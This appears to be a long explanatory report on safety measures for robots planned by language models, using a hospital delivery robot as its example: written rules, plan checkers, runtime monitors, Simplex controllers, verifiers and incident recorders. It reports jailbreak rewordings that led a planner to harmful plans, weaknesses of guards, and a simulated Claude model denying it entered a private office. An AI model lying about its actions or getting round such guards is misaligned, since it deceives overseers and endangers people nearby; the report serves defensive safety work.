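The rules about distance and meals conflict, because the robot can't hand a tray to a patient from a metre away. In Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot faces a similar conflict. Its orders send it to a dangerous pool, its rule of self-preservation drives it back, and it circles the pool indefinitely. The delivery robot could stop at the foot of the bed, leaving lunch out of the patient's reach. Ranking the rules would help, but only with conflicts that the hospital foresees. If the meal rule always came first, the robot might also push past visitors to reach the bed.

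A rule has no effect on a hazard that the planner doesn't know about. AutoRT's language model worked from another model's description of the scene, and Ahn and colleagues warn that motion blur or an imagined object could make that description wrong. If the description of the corridor leaves out a drip line across the floor, the planner may send the robot over it. Some hazards appear only when the job is finished. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the example of a robot that completes a cooking task but leaves a fire risk behind. Similarly, the delivery robot could hand over the tray and then park in front of a fire exit.

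Finally, a model may answer a written question correctly but still act unsafely when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always safe and honest. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home. They show that a written test can greatly overstate how safely a model will act.

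The delivery robot could correctly tell a nurse that it may not enter the isolation room, then mistake that room's door for the entrance to ward 4. It would still understand the rule and get a perfect score on a written test. The planner might also make the right decision, but the learned controller that carries it out could cut a corner too closely. The constitution is in the planner's prompt, and the controller may receive only the next step.

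Asking the robot afterwards what it did may not help. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

### Why use words at all?

Many dangers depend on context. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but not over someone's hand. An engineer could program a robot to keep hot liquids away from hands, but would need another rule for cats, another for laptops, and so on for everything else that hot water can damage. A language model can apply a rule like "don't pour hot liquids where they could hurt someone or damage something" to objects that the rule's author never considered.

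Sermanet and colleagues found some evidence that written rules carry over to new situations. They generated their robot constitutions entirely from pictures, yet one constitution raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the hospital injury questions from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent. They also argue that a shared constitution gives different models a common standard, and that smaller models may lack safety knowledge of their own.

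People who are not programmers can read the rules and object to them. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever someone approaches, while a hospital needs them to work among patients, and a ward sister can explain that difference. A model can also cite a rule when it refuses a request. In one live video test, it stopped a user from cutting a hand by citing entry 29, a rule to avoid harming living things. If a robot wrongly refuses to deliver a tray, staff can look up the entry it cited and propose a change. However, the model generates the citation, and the cited rule may not be the real cause of its decision.

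The constitution with the best score, however, is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues note that it would be hard for people to analyse and would slow the robot down if every prompt included it. The 32-rule version scored only two percentage points lower and is about one twenty-fourth as long, so hospital staff could read it in a quarter of an hour.

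## How can rules be enforced outside the planning model?

When a robot's rules exist only in a prompt, compliance depends on the planning model. A separate software guard can enforce the rules instead, but only if they are written in a form that software can check. For "Stay one metre from people", the guard can compare the measured distance to a person with the one-metre limit. "Do not harm anyone" is harder to check because the actions it forbids depend on where the robot is and what is around it.

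Guards can act at different points between the nurse's instruction and the robot's movement. AutoRT's reviewing model checked each task against a constitution before the robot moved. Other guards check actions one at a time, monitor the robot while it moves, or change the speeds that the controller sends to the motors. An early check can prevent a bad plan from starting, while a later check can use newer measurements, such as the position of a person who has just stepped into the corridor.

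### Translating rules into logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which turns general rules into specific ones for a particular place, then checks the planner's proposals against them. Before the robot starts work, a designer gives RoboGuard a few rules in English and a list of the commands the robot accepts, such as "goto" for driving somewhere. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, not harm anyone physically and avoid hazardous areas.

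As the robot moves, its mapping software builds a graph of the regions where it can drive and the objects around it, such as people, desks and doors. Links show which regions connect and which region the robot can reach each object from. A second language model, separate from the planner, reads the rules and the graph and writes the restrictions that follow from each rule. This model never receives the user's request, so a visitor who writes a request that manipulates the planner can't directly use it to change the restrictions.

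The second model writes the restrictions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. G means "always", F means "eventually", an exclamation mark means "not" and an arrow means "implies". Ravichandran and colleagues give this example of a rule that keeps a robot out of one region:

`G(!goto(region_1))`

The formula means that no step of the plan may send the robot to region 1. If region 1 were the hospital's isolation room, the second model could derive the formula from the general rule about hazardous areas.

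Temporal logic can also express rules that require the robot to leave a place. For places that the robot must not obstruct, RoboGuard's standing instructions suggest the formula `G(goto(a) -> F(!goto(a)))`, meaning that whenever the robot goes to place a, it must later do something other than go there. This would catch a plan in which the delivery robot hands over a tray and then parks in front of a fire exit. However, `F` ("eventually") sets no deadline, so a plan to move away after an hour would also satisfy the formula.

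RoboGuard joins all the restrictions into one formula and converts it into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. It then runs the plan through the automaton, which changes state at each step. If the last state is acceptable, the plan satisfies every restriction. This check uses no language model, so the wording of a request can't influence it.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe repairing a bad plan as finding one that follows the original as closely as the restrictions allow, but their published algorithm is simpler. If the plan passes, the robot receives it unchanged. If it fails, RoboGuard discards it and returns the safety restrictions instead. For example, if a delivery route included a forbidden detour through the pharmacy, the planner would have to propose another route within the restrictions, because the algorithm would not remove only the detour.

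The team proves that the output always satisfies the restrictions, whatever the planner proposes. The proof doesn't show that the second model wrote the right restrictions, and mistakes in those restrictions caused the failures in their tests. In some scenes, for instance, the second model needed to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

### How well plan checks work

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, colliding with a person and secretly watching someone. They wrote ten versions of each request and tried them on randomised maps of small indoor, large indoor and outdoor spaces, for 210 trials per type of attack. The planner, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, rejected almost all plainly worded requests. When an automated attack reworded the requests, the planner produced harmful plans in 92.3 per cent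 of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it.

Attackers who could see RoboGuard's restrictions and the map succeeded slightly more often, in 5.2 per cent of trials. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. In real-world tests on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, the attack worked for all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and for none with it.

These results depended on how carefully the second model reasoned. When it wrote restrictions without first working through the rules step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded in the office scenes rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. When its answers were also made more random, the figure rose to 25.7 per cent. An operator who replaced the second model with a smaller, faster one would therefore need to test the guard again, even though the logical check had not changed.

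An independent comparison found a smaller benefit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected six guards to the same simulated household robot in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They gave it 300 hazardous instructions, reworded by five kinds of attack, and 300 safe ones. The hazards included fires, electric shocks and poisoning. The table shows results for five of the guards with a GPT-4o planner. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action, Llama Guard 3 Vision is trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, and MADRA has several language-model agents debate a request.

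| Guard | What it checks | Hazards that occurred | Guard's own processing time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 35.6% | Almost none |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 23.9% | 7.6 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The instruction | 20.1% | Under 1 second |
| MADRA | The instruction | 13.4% | 9.7 seconds |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 5.8% | 22.8 seconds |

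RoboGuard halved the harm in Wang and colleagues' test, but reduced it by more than 97 per cent in tests by its developers, Ravichandran and colleagues. One difference is that the developers' robot mainly drove around and inspected things, so a list of forbidden places and objects could cover many of the dangers. A household robot can also cause a fire by using two permitted objects together. RoboGuard let through 82 per cent of Wang and colleagues' hazardous instructions, though the robot often failed to complete them.

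RoboSafe prevented the most harm. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that pauses before each action to check recent actions against rules about their order, and then checks the current scene for hazards. It expresses both checks as short pieces of code that ordinary software can run, and it can block the action or ask for a new plan. But in Wang and colleagues' test it also blocked 91 per cent of safe instructions. The robot finished only 11.3 per cent of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8 per cent with no guard and 63.8 per cent with AgentSpec. A hospital would probably switch off a guard that stopped nine out of ten meal deliveries, and would then have no protection.

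Wang and colleagues also found that giving a guard more information could make it less effective. When Llama Guard received the robot's camera image along with the instruction, hazards rose from 20.1 to 28.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the ordinary household objects in the image drew attention away from the dangerous part of the instruction.

Another disadvantage of checking each action is that the guard often intervened after the robot had carried out part of the plan. For example, a guard may stop a kitchen robot from putting a towel on a hot stove only after the robot has turned the stove on. The guard then has to deal with the hot stove as well.

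### Watching the robot as it works

The runtime governance layer designed by Qin and colleagues keeps supervising a robot after it starts moving, because the conditions under which a plan was approved may change. The planner can't send motor commands itself and must request a "capability", a packaged skill such as driving to a location or grasping an object. Each capability comes with a description of the permissions and conditions it requires, its level of risk and whether the robot can undo it.

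If the delivery robot's planner submits a request to drive to ward 4, the admission check tests whether the hospital has registered driving as a capability for this robot in this building, and whether the robot has permission to use it. The layer can accept, reject or postpone the request, or refer it to a person.

If the policy check accepts the request, it examines details such as the destination, speed and force. It can then allow, deny or modify the action, or refer it to a person. Modifying the action is often the most useful choice. If the planner requests 1.2 metres per second and the limit near patients is 0.6, the robot can make the delivery at the lower speed without a new plan.

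Once the robot is moving, a component called the watcher compares sensor readings and progress with the rules. It checks for excessive speed or force, entry into forbidden zones, people who are too close and steps that take too long. When it detects a problem, a recovery manager selects the response. It might allow a limited number of retries, return the robot to an earlier safe position or stop the task. The right choice depends on the setting. A simulated robot can retry a failed grasp, but a real one holding something fragile may need to pause until a person has checked the situation.

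People can intervene at any point. The hospital could require a nurse's approval before the robot enters certain rooms, allow any staff member to stop it, and let a trained operator take direct control. Qin and colleagues include these powers in the rules, so the robot waits for approval when required.

In the 1,000 simulated trials mentioned earlier, Qin and colleagues' layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions before they started. Imitations of AutoRT and RoboGuard intercepted the same share. A simpler set of fixed rules intercepted 59.5 per cent, because it missed violations that depended on the situation, such as entering a forbidden zone or acting without a person's approval.

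The three designs tied partly because they used the same rules for checking requests and so made the same decisions. Qin and colleagues wrote their own versions of AutoRT and RoboGuard for the experiment, so the tie doesn't show that the original systems would perform equally well. None of the designs rejected a legitimate action, but the simulation had a clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions, which a hospital often won't have.

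The imitations of AutoRT and RoboGuard detected no violations after an action started because they had no component to check for them. The real RoboGuard is less static. On the Jackal robot, it set no restrictions about people while the map contained no people, then added a restriction when the robot discovered a person. It could then reject the planner's next proposal, but it could not supervise a movement already under way.

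The 61.3 per cent detection rate of Qin and colleagues' own design, reported earlier, is weak evidence of how well a real watcher would perform, because it mostly reflects a setting that the researchers chose. In the simulation, the watcher detected each violation with a fixed probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment, for an average of 0.6. When Qin and colleagues raised this probability to 1.0 in every environment, the watcher detected 96.4 per cent of violations and no unsafe action continued. On a physical robot, detection depends on the sensors and software, and greater sensitivity brings more false alarms, which the published results for different settings don't count.

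Detection also varied by type of violation. The watcher caught 73.5 per cent of speeding violations but only 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person was too close. Qin and colleagues had designed it to check for nearby people only under the profile for spaces shared with humans. That may be reasonable for a simulator, but it creates a risk for operators. If the hospital's technicians set up the delivery robot under the testing profile and forgot to change it, the watcher would ignore patients in the corridor and report no fault.

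Experiments that removed one component at a time suggest that each does a different job. Without the admission check, interception of unauthorised actions fell from 97.2 to 50.9 per cent, and without the policy check it fell to 56.7 per cent. Removing the watcher left interception unchanged but reduced detection during movement to zero. Without the recovery manager, the robot recovered from 31.1 per cent of failures instead of 93 per cent.

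Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both advance checks, and they found no exceptions in 240,000 logged decisions. The proof assumes that the only route to the motors runs through the checks, which was true by design in the simulation. On a real robot, a maintenance port or the manufacturer's remote-control channel could be another route, so an inspector would need to examine the wiring and software as well as the proof.

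The advance checks took less than one microsecond in simulation. Qin and colleagues expect message passing on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which is still short compared with the 10 to 100 milliseconds of a typical navigation loop. RoboGuard's 7.6 seconds came mostly from using a language model to work out what the rules meant in each scene. An operator can combine the two approaches by using a language model to update the restrictions when the map changes and fast software to apply them at every step.

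Qin and colleagues' guard layer can also crash, in which case the robot stops by default. Stopping may be the wrong response if the robot is blocking an exit. The layer can only check named actions, which a VLA that turns images directly into movement may never produce. For such controllers, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the robot's movement, for example its speed or the area it can reach.

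### Keeping a simpler controller ready

The Simplex architecture checks whether a robot could still reach a safe state after carrying out a command from a learned controller. This avoids having to judge whether a single motor command is correct, which is hard to do. Engineers developed the architecture to test new controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them.

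In the hospital, the high-performance controller could be a VLA that steers smoothly around beds and trolleys, while the safe controller only brakes in a straight line. The monitor lets the VLA drive as long as braking would still keep the robot at least one metre from everyone. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs half a metre to stop, plus 0.3 metres if the monitor and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to react. With the one-metre margin, the monitor must hand over to the safe controller when a stationary person is 1.8 metres away. If the robot carries soup and can brake only half as hard, the distance rises to 2.3 metres.

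The safe controller doesn't have to finish the delivery. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating a controller's capability from its authority. The learned controller can be very capable, but it can move the robot only while the monitor permits it. The hospital can then replace the VLA with a newer one without proving the new model safe, provided that the brakes and monitor still work correctly and the robot weight and speed values they rely on are still right.

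Aircraft use the same principle. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, draws many of its examples from this system.

A cautious monitor makes a robot less useful. If engineers can only prove that braking works at low speeds on dry floors, the monitor has to brake whenever the robot goes faster, even when the danger is slight. To address this, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, prepare several safe controllers and calculate during operation which conditions each can handle, so the monitor can choose one that suits the situation. In their tests, path-following mobile robots stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced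 faults. The method also kept a robot safe when its main controller had learned by imitating examples.

The learned controller can also cause repeated stops if it doesn't receive information about the handovers. It may keep driving towards the same bed, and the monitor may keep braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that sends limited information from the safe controller to the learned one to reduce unnecessary interventions.

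### Limiting speed near a person

A guard can also adjust a command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe, instead of replacing the controller. The usual mathematical tool is a control barrier function, a number that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For the hospital's one-metre rule, a suitable function is the distance to the person minus the minimum distance:

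h = d − d_min

The guard doesn't wait until h reaches zero. It limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as the robot approaches the boundary. In symbols, the rate of change of h must be at least −αh, where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If the person stands still and the robot drives straight towards them at speed v, h falls at a rate of v. The condition therefore becomes a speed limit:

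v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α set to 0.5 per second and a minimum distance of 1 metre, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second from 3 metres away, and at up to 0.25 metres per second from 1.5 metres. At 1 metre the limit is zero. If the controller requests 0.8 metres per second from 3 metres away, the guard passes the command through unchanged. If it requests the same speed from 2 metres, the guard reduces it to 0.5. For robots that can also turn or move sideways, the guard solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one requested.

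A robot that always drives at the limit halves its remaining margin to the one-metre boundary about every 1.4 seconds. If it starts 3 metres away, it is 2 metres away after 1.4 seconds and 1.5 metres away after 2.8 seconds. In theory it keeps getting closer to the boundary but never crosses it.

A higher α would let the robot keep its speed for longer and then brake harder. With α set to 2 per second, it could still approach at 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, but it would have to brake four times as hard as it would at the same speed with α at 0.5, which might make the trays slide or the wheels skid. The calculation assumes that the robot reaches each new speed instantly, so a heavy robot needs a more detailed model that includes its braking.

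People in a corridor don't usually stand still. If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the distance shrinks because of both movements, and the limit becomes:

v ≤ α(d − d_min) − w

| Distance to the person | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | −0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.25 m/s | −0.75 m/s |

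At 3 metres the robot must already be standing still. At 2 metres the limit is negative, so it must back away at half a metre per second. If there is a bed behind it, no available command satisfies the condition. The guard can stop the robot, but the person will still break the one-metre rule by continuing to walk. The hospital should decide in advance whether its rule covers the distance or only the robot's movement, because a distance rule would make the robot reverse down corridors away from visitors.

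Speed limits of this kind also have practical drawbacks. Jäger and colleagues point out that such guards have to solve an optimisation problem while the robot moves, and can cause "chattering", in which commands switch rapidly back and forth. This would shake a passenger or a tray of drinks.

### When the measured distance is wrong

The guarantee applies to the distance the software uses. If the robot's scanner adds half a metre to every reading, then when a motionless person is 2.5 metres away, the guard receives a distance of 3 metres and allows 1.0 metre per second instead of 0.75. The guard still slows the robot correctly for the distances it receives, so the robot never breaks the rule in the calculation. But the robot can settle half a metre from the person, where its scanner reads 1 metre. If the scanner added more than a metre, the speed limit would still be above zero when the robot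 touched the person.

Engineers can allow for errors of known size. If tests show that readings are never more than half a metre too long, setting the minimum distance to 1.5 metres keeps the true distance above 1 metre. The larger minimum also slows the robot, limiting it to 0.75 metres per second at a measured distance of 3 metres. The margin doesn't help if the software fails to detect a person, because the guard then has no distance to correct and sets no limit.

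Experiments with CORE, another guard from the University of Pennsylvania, show that enforcing a limit is different from working out where it applies. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is designed to recognise dangers that nobody has listed. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, takes the camera image and writes a restriction such as "avoid the area around the wet-floor sign". Other software finds the sign in the image, works out where it is on the floor and marks the surrounding area as unsafe. A control barrier function then keeps the robot out of that area.

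In 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, CORE behaved correctly 57 times. A guard that only avoided physical obstacles prevented none of the unsafe behaviour, since a robot can drive between two traffic cones without touching either. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. None of the failures in either test came from the barrier function. In simulation, the vision-language model sometimes recognised a hazard too late, and on the real robot most failures came from hazards that the software had misidentified or located incorrectly.

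CORE's guarantee assumes that the robot identifies an unsafe area before entering it, but the chosen model took 4.1 seconds on average to interpret an image. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel about 4 metres in that time. Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that allows for missed detections. It covers 90 per cent of journeys if their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is correct.

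A second copy of the same camera and software could miss the same person as the first. *Synergistic Simplex*, which extends Simplex from control to perception, therefore recommends different algorithms or types of sensor, because these are less likely to fail together. On the delivery robot, a laser scanner could detect an obstacle when the camera software fails to recognise a patient in a white gown against a white wall. The scanner wouldn't identify the obstacle as a person, but the robot doesn't need that information to stop. Many robots also have certified safety functions with known failure rates, such as a scanner that cuts power to the motors. These functions work independently of everything described here.

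### Checking that a step worked

A robot that obeys every speed limit can still fail to deliver a patient's lunch. The tray may stick in the compartment, or the planner may record a delivery just because the arm completed its movement. An unnoticed failure can also become a safety problem if the next step depends on the failed one, as when a robot starts to pour into a cup it failed to pick up.

*RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether an action is possible before the robot attempts it and whether it had the intended effect afterwards. The system uses small programs called verifiers, each specialised for certain actions, objects and sensors. To check a grasp, one verifier might use touch sensors in the fingers, another check how far the gripper closed, and a third compare a camera image with a simulated picture of the expected result. Different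 objects need different checks, because a gripper closes almost completely around a needle but stays wide open around a bottle.

Each verifier returns a yes-or-no decision, a confidence level, an explanation and, if the action failed, a suggested recovery plan. The plan might be to repeat the action, go back several steps, fetch a replacement object or call a person. RobAuditor combines the verifiers' answers into one result. It can run these checks while the robot waits or after the task has ended, but only a check made before the next step can prevent one failure from causing another.

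Kenghagho and colleagues demonstrated the system in sterility testing, in which laboratories check medical products for contamination. A robot had to pick up a transparent canister and insert it into a tightly fitting tray. When someone unexpectedly moved the canister, the grasp failed. RobAuditor reported the failure and produced a recovery plan, which the robot followed to complete the insertion. This was a proof of concept, and the team does not report how often the verifiers wrongly approved a failed action.

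The published method for combining results can also produce false alarms in long tasks. It multiplies the confidence values of the separate steps and counts the task as successful only if the product is above 0.5. If six steps each pass with 90 per cent confidence, the product is 0.53 and the task passes. A seventh such step lowers the product to 0.48, and the task fails even though every check was positive. A hospital that used this method for a delivery with many steps would need to adjust the threshold or check the important steps separately.

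Verifiers also need some supervision. Kenghagho and colleagues let developers add new verifiers as plug-ins, and they say that controlling how people write them is an unsolved problem. A badly written verifier could report that a patient had received a meal whenever the compartment was empty, even if the tray was on the floor.

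## What should a robot record?

When a guard misses a person or a verifier wrongly reports a delivery, an investigator has only the data that the robot saved. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing, argued that robots should carry a standard equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They called it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

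An aircraft recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep only 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Robots vary much more than aircraft or cars. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) acknowledged that researchers still had to work out which data a robot should save, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

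*Robot Accident Investigation*, by members of the same group, works through the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. Its recorder would hold camera images, sound, touches, motor commands, actual joint positions, everything the robot says or displays, its battery level, its network connection and its position in the building. It would also hold the robot's high-level decisions, the audio of each spoken command and the speech software's transcript of it. An investigator could compare the audio with the transcript to tell whether a nurse had named the wrong ward or the robot had misheard.

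In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) added data from outside the robot, such as from a smart home's sensors. In the hospital, this data would come from the lifts and automatic doors.

### The draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a free-to-use draft open standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The recorder stores one record about the robot, one about its own contents, and as many records of the robot's operation as it has room for.

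| Record | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Name, manufacturer, contact details of a responsible person, name and version of the recorder | Robot's version and serial number, operator |
| Contents | Number of records stored, position for the next one, date and time of the oldest and newest | Manufacturer's own fields |
| Operation | Time on the robot's clock | Motor commands and actual positions; battery; touch, infrared, line-following, motion and temperature sensors; sound; camera images; text commands and replies; decision code and reason; Wi-Fi; manufacturer's own fields |

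Every record also carries its size, the date and time on the recorder's clock, and a checksum. A checksum is a short number calculated from the record's contents and used to detect accidental damage. When the storage is full, each new operation record replaces the oldest.

One of the draft's examples comes from a two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Two sensors give higher readings than the rest, the wheels have turned by different amounts, and the decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". According to a note, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. An investigator could not interpret the code alone, because each manufacturer or operator chooses its own codes. The example gives the wheels' actual positions but not the commands that moved them.

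Modern aircraft recorders log more than 1,000 measurements, but a robot's operation record could comply with the draft while containing only times, a size and a checksum. The draft has no standard field for a laser scanner, the robot's position in a building, the version of its rules or a guard's verdict, so the hospital would have to put these in the manufacturer's fields. The serial number is optional, which could make it hard to tell ten identical delivery robots apart. The draft also contains technical errors, such as specifying a 64-bit checksum but leaving room for only 32 bits.

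Winfield tested an early version on a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021) describes how the robot followed a black line and steered round a potted plant and another obstacle, while the recorder requested data once a second. The sensor readings and motor commands changed as the robot met each obstacle. Winfield's earlier design, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), included a decision code, but the test didn't log one. The test therefore showed that the recorder could collect readings, but not that those readings would explain a decision. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions another version for a robot named MIRO but gives no results.

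Winfield and colleagues labelled their 2022 draft version 0.1 and promised later versions, but their project's list of *Publications and useful links*, which runs to February 2025, includes none. They presented the draft to robotics experts and policymakers at a UK parliamentary group's roundtable, according to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *EBBHRD* project aimed to extend the idea to conversations between people and robots. The recorder that Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) built for a powered exoskeleton in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* saved 12 values a second in a file on a laptop. People who proposed the recorder were involved in all of this work, so it is not evidence that the wider industry has adopted their standard.

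### Recording for different readers

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each group that needs to understand a robot: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE (2021) lists it as active and offers it free of charge.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) summarises the draft standard's levels for accident investigators. Level 1 requires a device that can play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident. Level 2 requires a log of sensor readings, users' commands and motor outputs, all with the date and time. Level 3 adds high-level decisions and requires an open or industry-standard format. No such format existed for robots in general in 2021, and the ethical black box draft was an attempt to supply one. Level 4 adds the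 reasons for the robot's high-level decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log.

The step to level 4 matters most for robots that plan with AI models. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* notes that simple recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong but not why. Winfield, Booth and colleagues describe a fictional company that is designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and settles for level 3, because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. The delivery robot's planner can produce steps that no engineer wrote, so the same reasoning would put that robot at level 4.

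Compliance with IEEE 7001 means little without a stated level and group, because a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group. Level 1 for users is a manual, so a robot with a manual and no recorder would comply.

### One stop in the corridor

Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 0.8 metres per second when a person steps out three metres ahead and stands still. A complete decision record might look like this:

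| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Record 48,213; delivery robot 7; serial number 0417 |
| Clock | Matched to the hospital's time server 40 seconds earlier; error below 5 milliseconds |
| Task | Take a tray to ward 4 |
| Software | Planner 3.2, prompt 18, person detector 6.0, controller 5.1, guard 2.4 |
| Rules | Version 12, with a hash of the text |
| Sensed at 14:32:07.100 | Scanner: obstacle at 3.0 m. Camera: person, 94% confidence. Speed: 0.8 m/s. Image and scan saved |
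| Proposed at 14:32:07.340 | Replace "follow corridor" with "wait" |
| Planner's stated reason | "Person in path" |
| Guard's verdict at 14:32:07.341 | Allowed under rule 1: requested speed 0, limit 1.0 m/s at this distance |
| Command at 14:32:07.342 | Slow to 0 m/s, losing 1 m/s each second |
| Movement measured | Wheels began to slow at 14:32:07.400 and stopped at 14:32:08.200; motion sensor agrees; person 2.4 m away |
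| Missing data | None |
| Result | Way clear at 14:32:14; robot resumed in record 48,214 |

A real record would also need protection against alteration.

The times are useful only if the clocks in the robot's parts are synchronized. Cameras, scanners and motor controllers often have their own clocks. If the camera's clock were half a second fast, the image would be stamped 14:32:07.600, and the robot would seem to have started braking 0.2 seconds before anyone appeared on camera. An investigator might conclude that the camera had played no part in the stop. Under the draft standard, the robot's records include the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, which helps to match those two clocks but doesn't reveal a difference between the camera's clock and the motor controllers'.

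A robot needs to record separate version numbers for its rules and each piece of software because any of these can change without the others. If a hospital robot stopped correctly in May and hit someone in June under the same rules, the hospital could check whether the software that detects people had changed in between.

The robot should record the guard's verdict even when the guard approves the planner's choice. If the robot logged only refusals, a crashed guard would look the same in the log as one that had found nothing wrong. The "missing data" entry has a similar purpose. During a mock accident with the exoskeleton, a fault kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the recorder, so the investigators were unsure of one finding.

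Comparing the command with the measured movement shows whether a failure came from a bad decision or a mechanical fault. Wheel sensors alone may not be enough, because the wheels can lock on a wet floor while the robot keeps sliding. The motion sensor would register the slide.

The stop takes 1.1 seconds, from the camera image to standstill. The draft standard suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds by default. At that rate, an investigator might see the robot moving in one record and stationary in the next, with no data from the stop itself. The hospital would need to save data much more often, at least around events like this one.

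### The storage problem

A decision record of this kind takes up about two kilobytes, so even one per second would fill only about 7 megabytes an hour. Motor data need more space. A humanoid with 30 joints might save three 8-byte values per joint (position, speed and force, for example) 500 times a second:

30 × 3 × 8 × 500 = 360,000 bytes, or 0.36 MB, per second

That makes 1.3 gigabytes an hour, which is easy to store. Images are the main difficulty. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has three bytes per pixel, and a typical camera takes 30 images a second:

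640 × 480 × 3 × 30 = 27,648,000 bytes, or about 27.6 MB, per second

Many robots have several cameras, and even one modest camera produces about 100 gigabytes an hour, 77 times as much as all the robot's joints combined. At that rate, one camera would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten hours.

Robot makers often start with the recording tools in ROS, the Robot Operating System. ROS is a free software framework in which a robot's components exchange messages on named channels called "topics". A recorder subscribes to the topics and saves the messages in a file called a bag. The current recorder in ROS 2, *Rosbag2*, can record every topic or only those on a list.

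MCAP is an open file format for such recordings and the default in ROS 2, according to its developers. An MCAP file describes how its messages are laid out, which helps an investigator who opens it years later without the maker's software. MCAP's *Introduction* criticises the older ROS 2 format for not being fully self-contained. An MCAP file can also hold attachments, such as a sensor's calibration data or, for the hospital, the full text of the rules.

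### What each saving can lose

The simplest way to reduce storage is to record less. The draft standard suggests that one camera image every ten seconds might be enough if the robot moves slowly. That cuts the number of images by a factor of 300 and the data to about a third of a gigabyte an hour before compression. But at 0.8 metres per second, the delivery robot travels eight metres between images, so it could hit someone who appears in none of them. An operator can also leave out whole topics, but then has to guess which ones an investigator will need.

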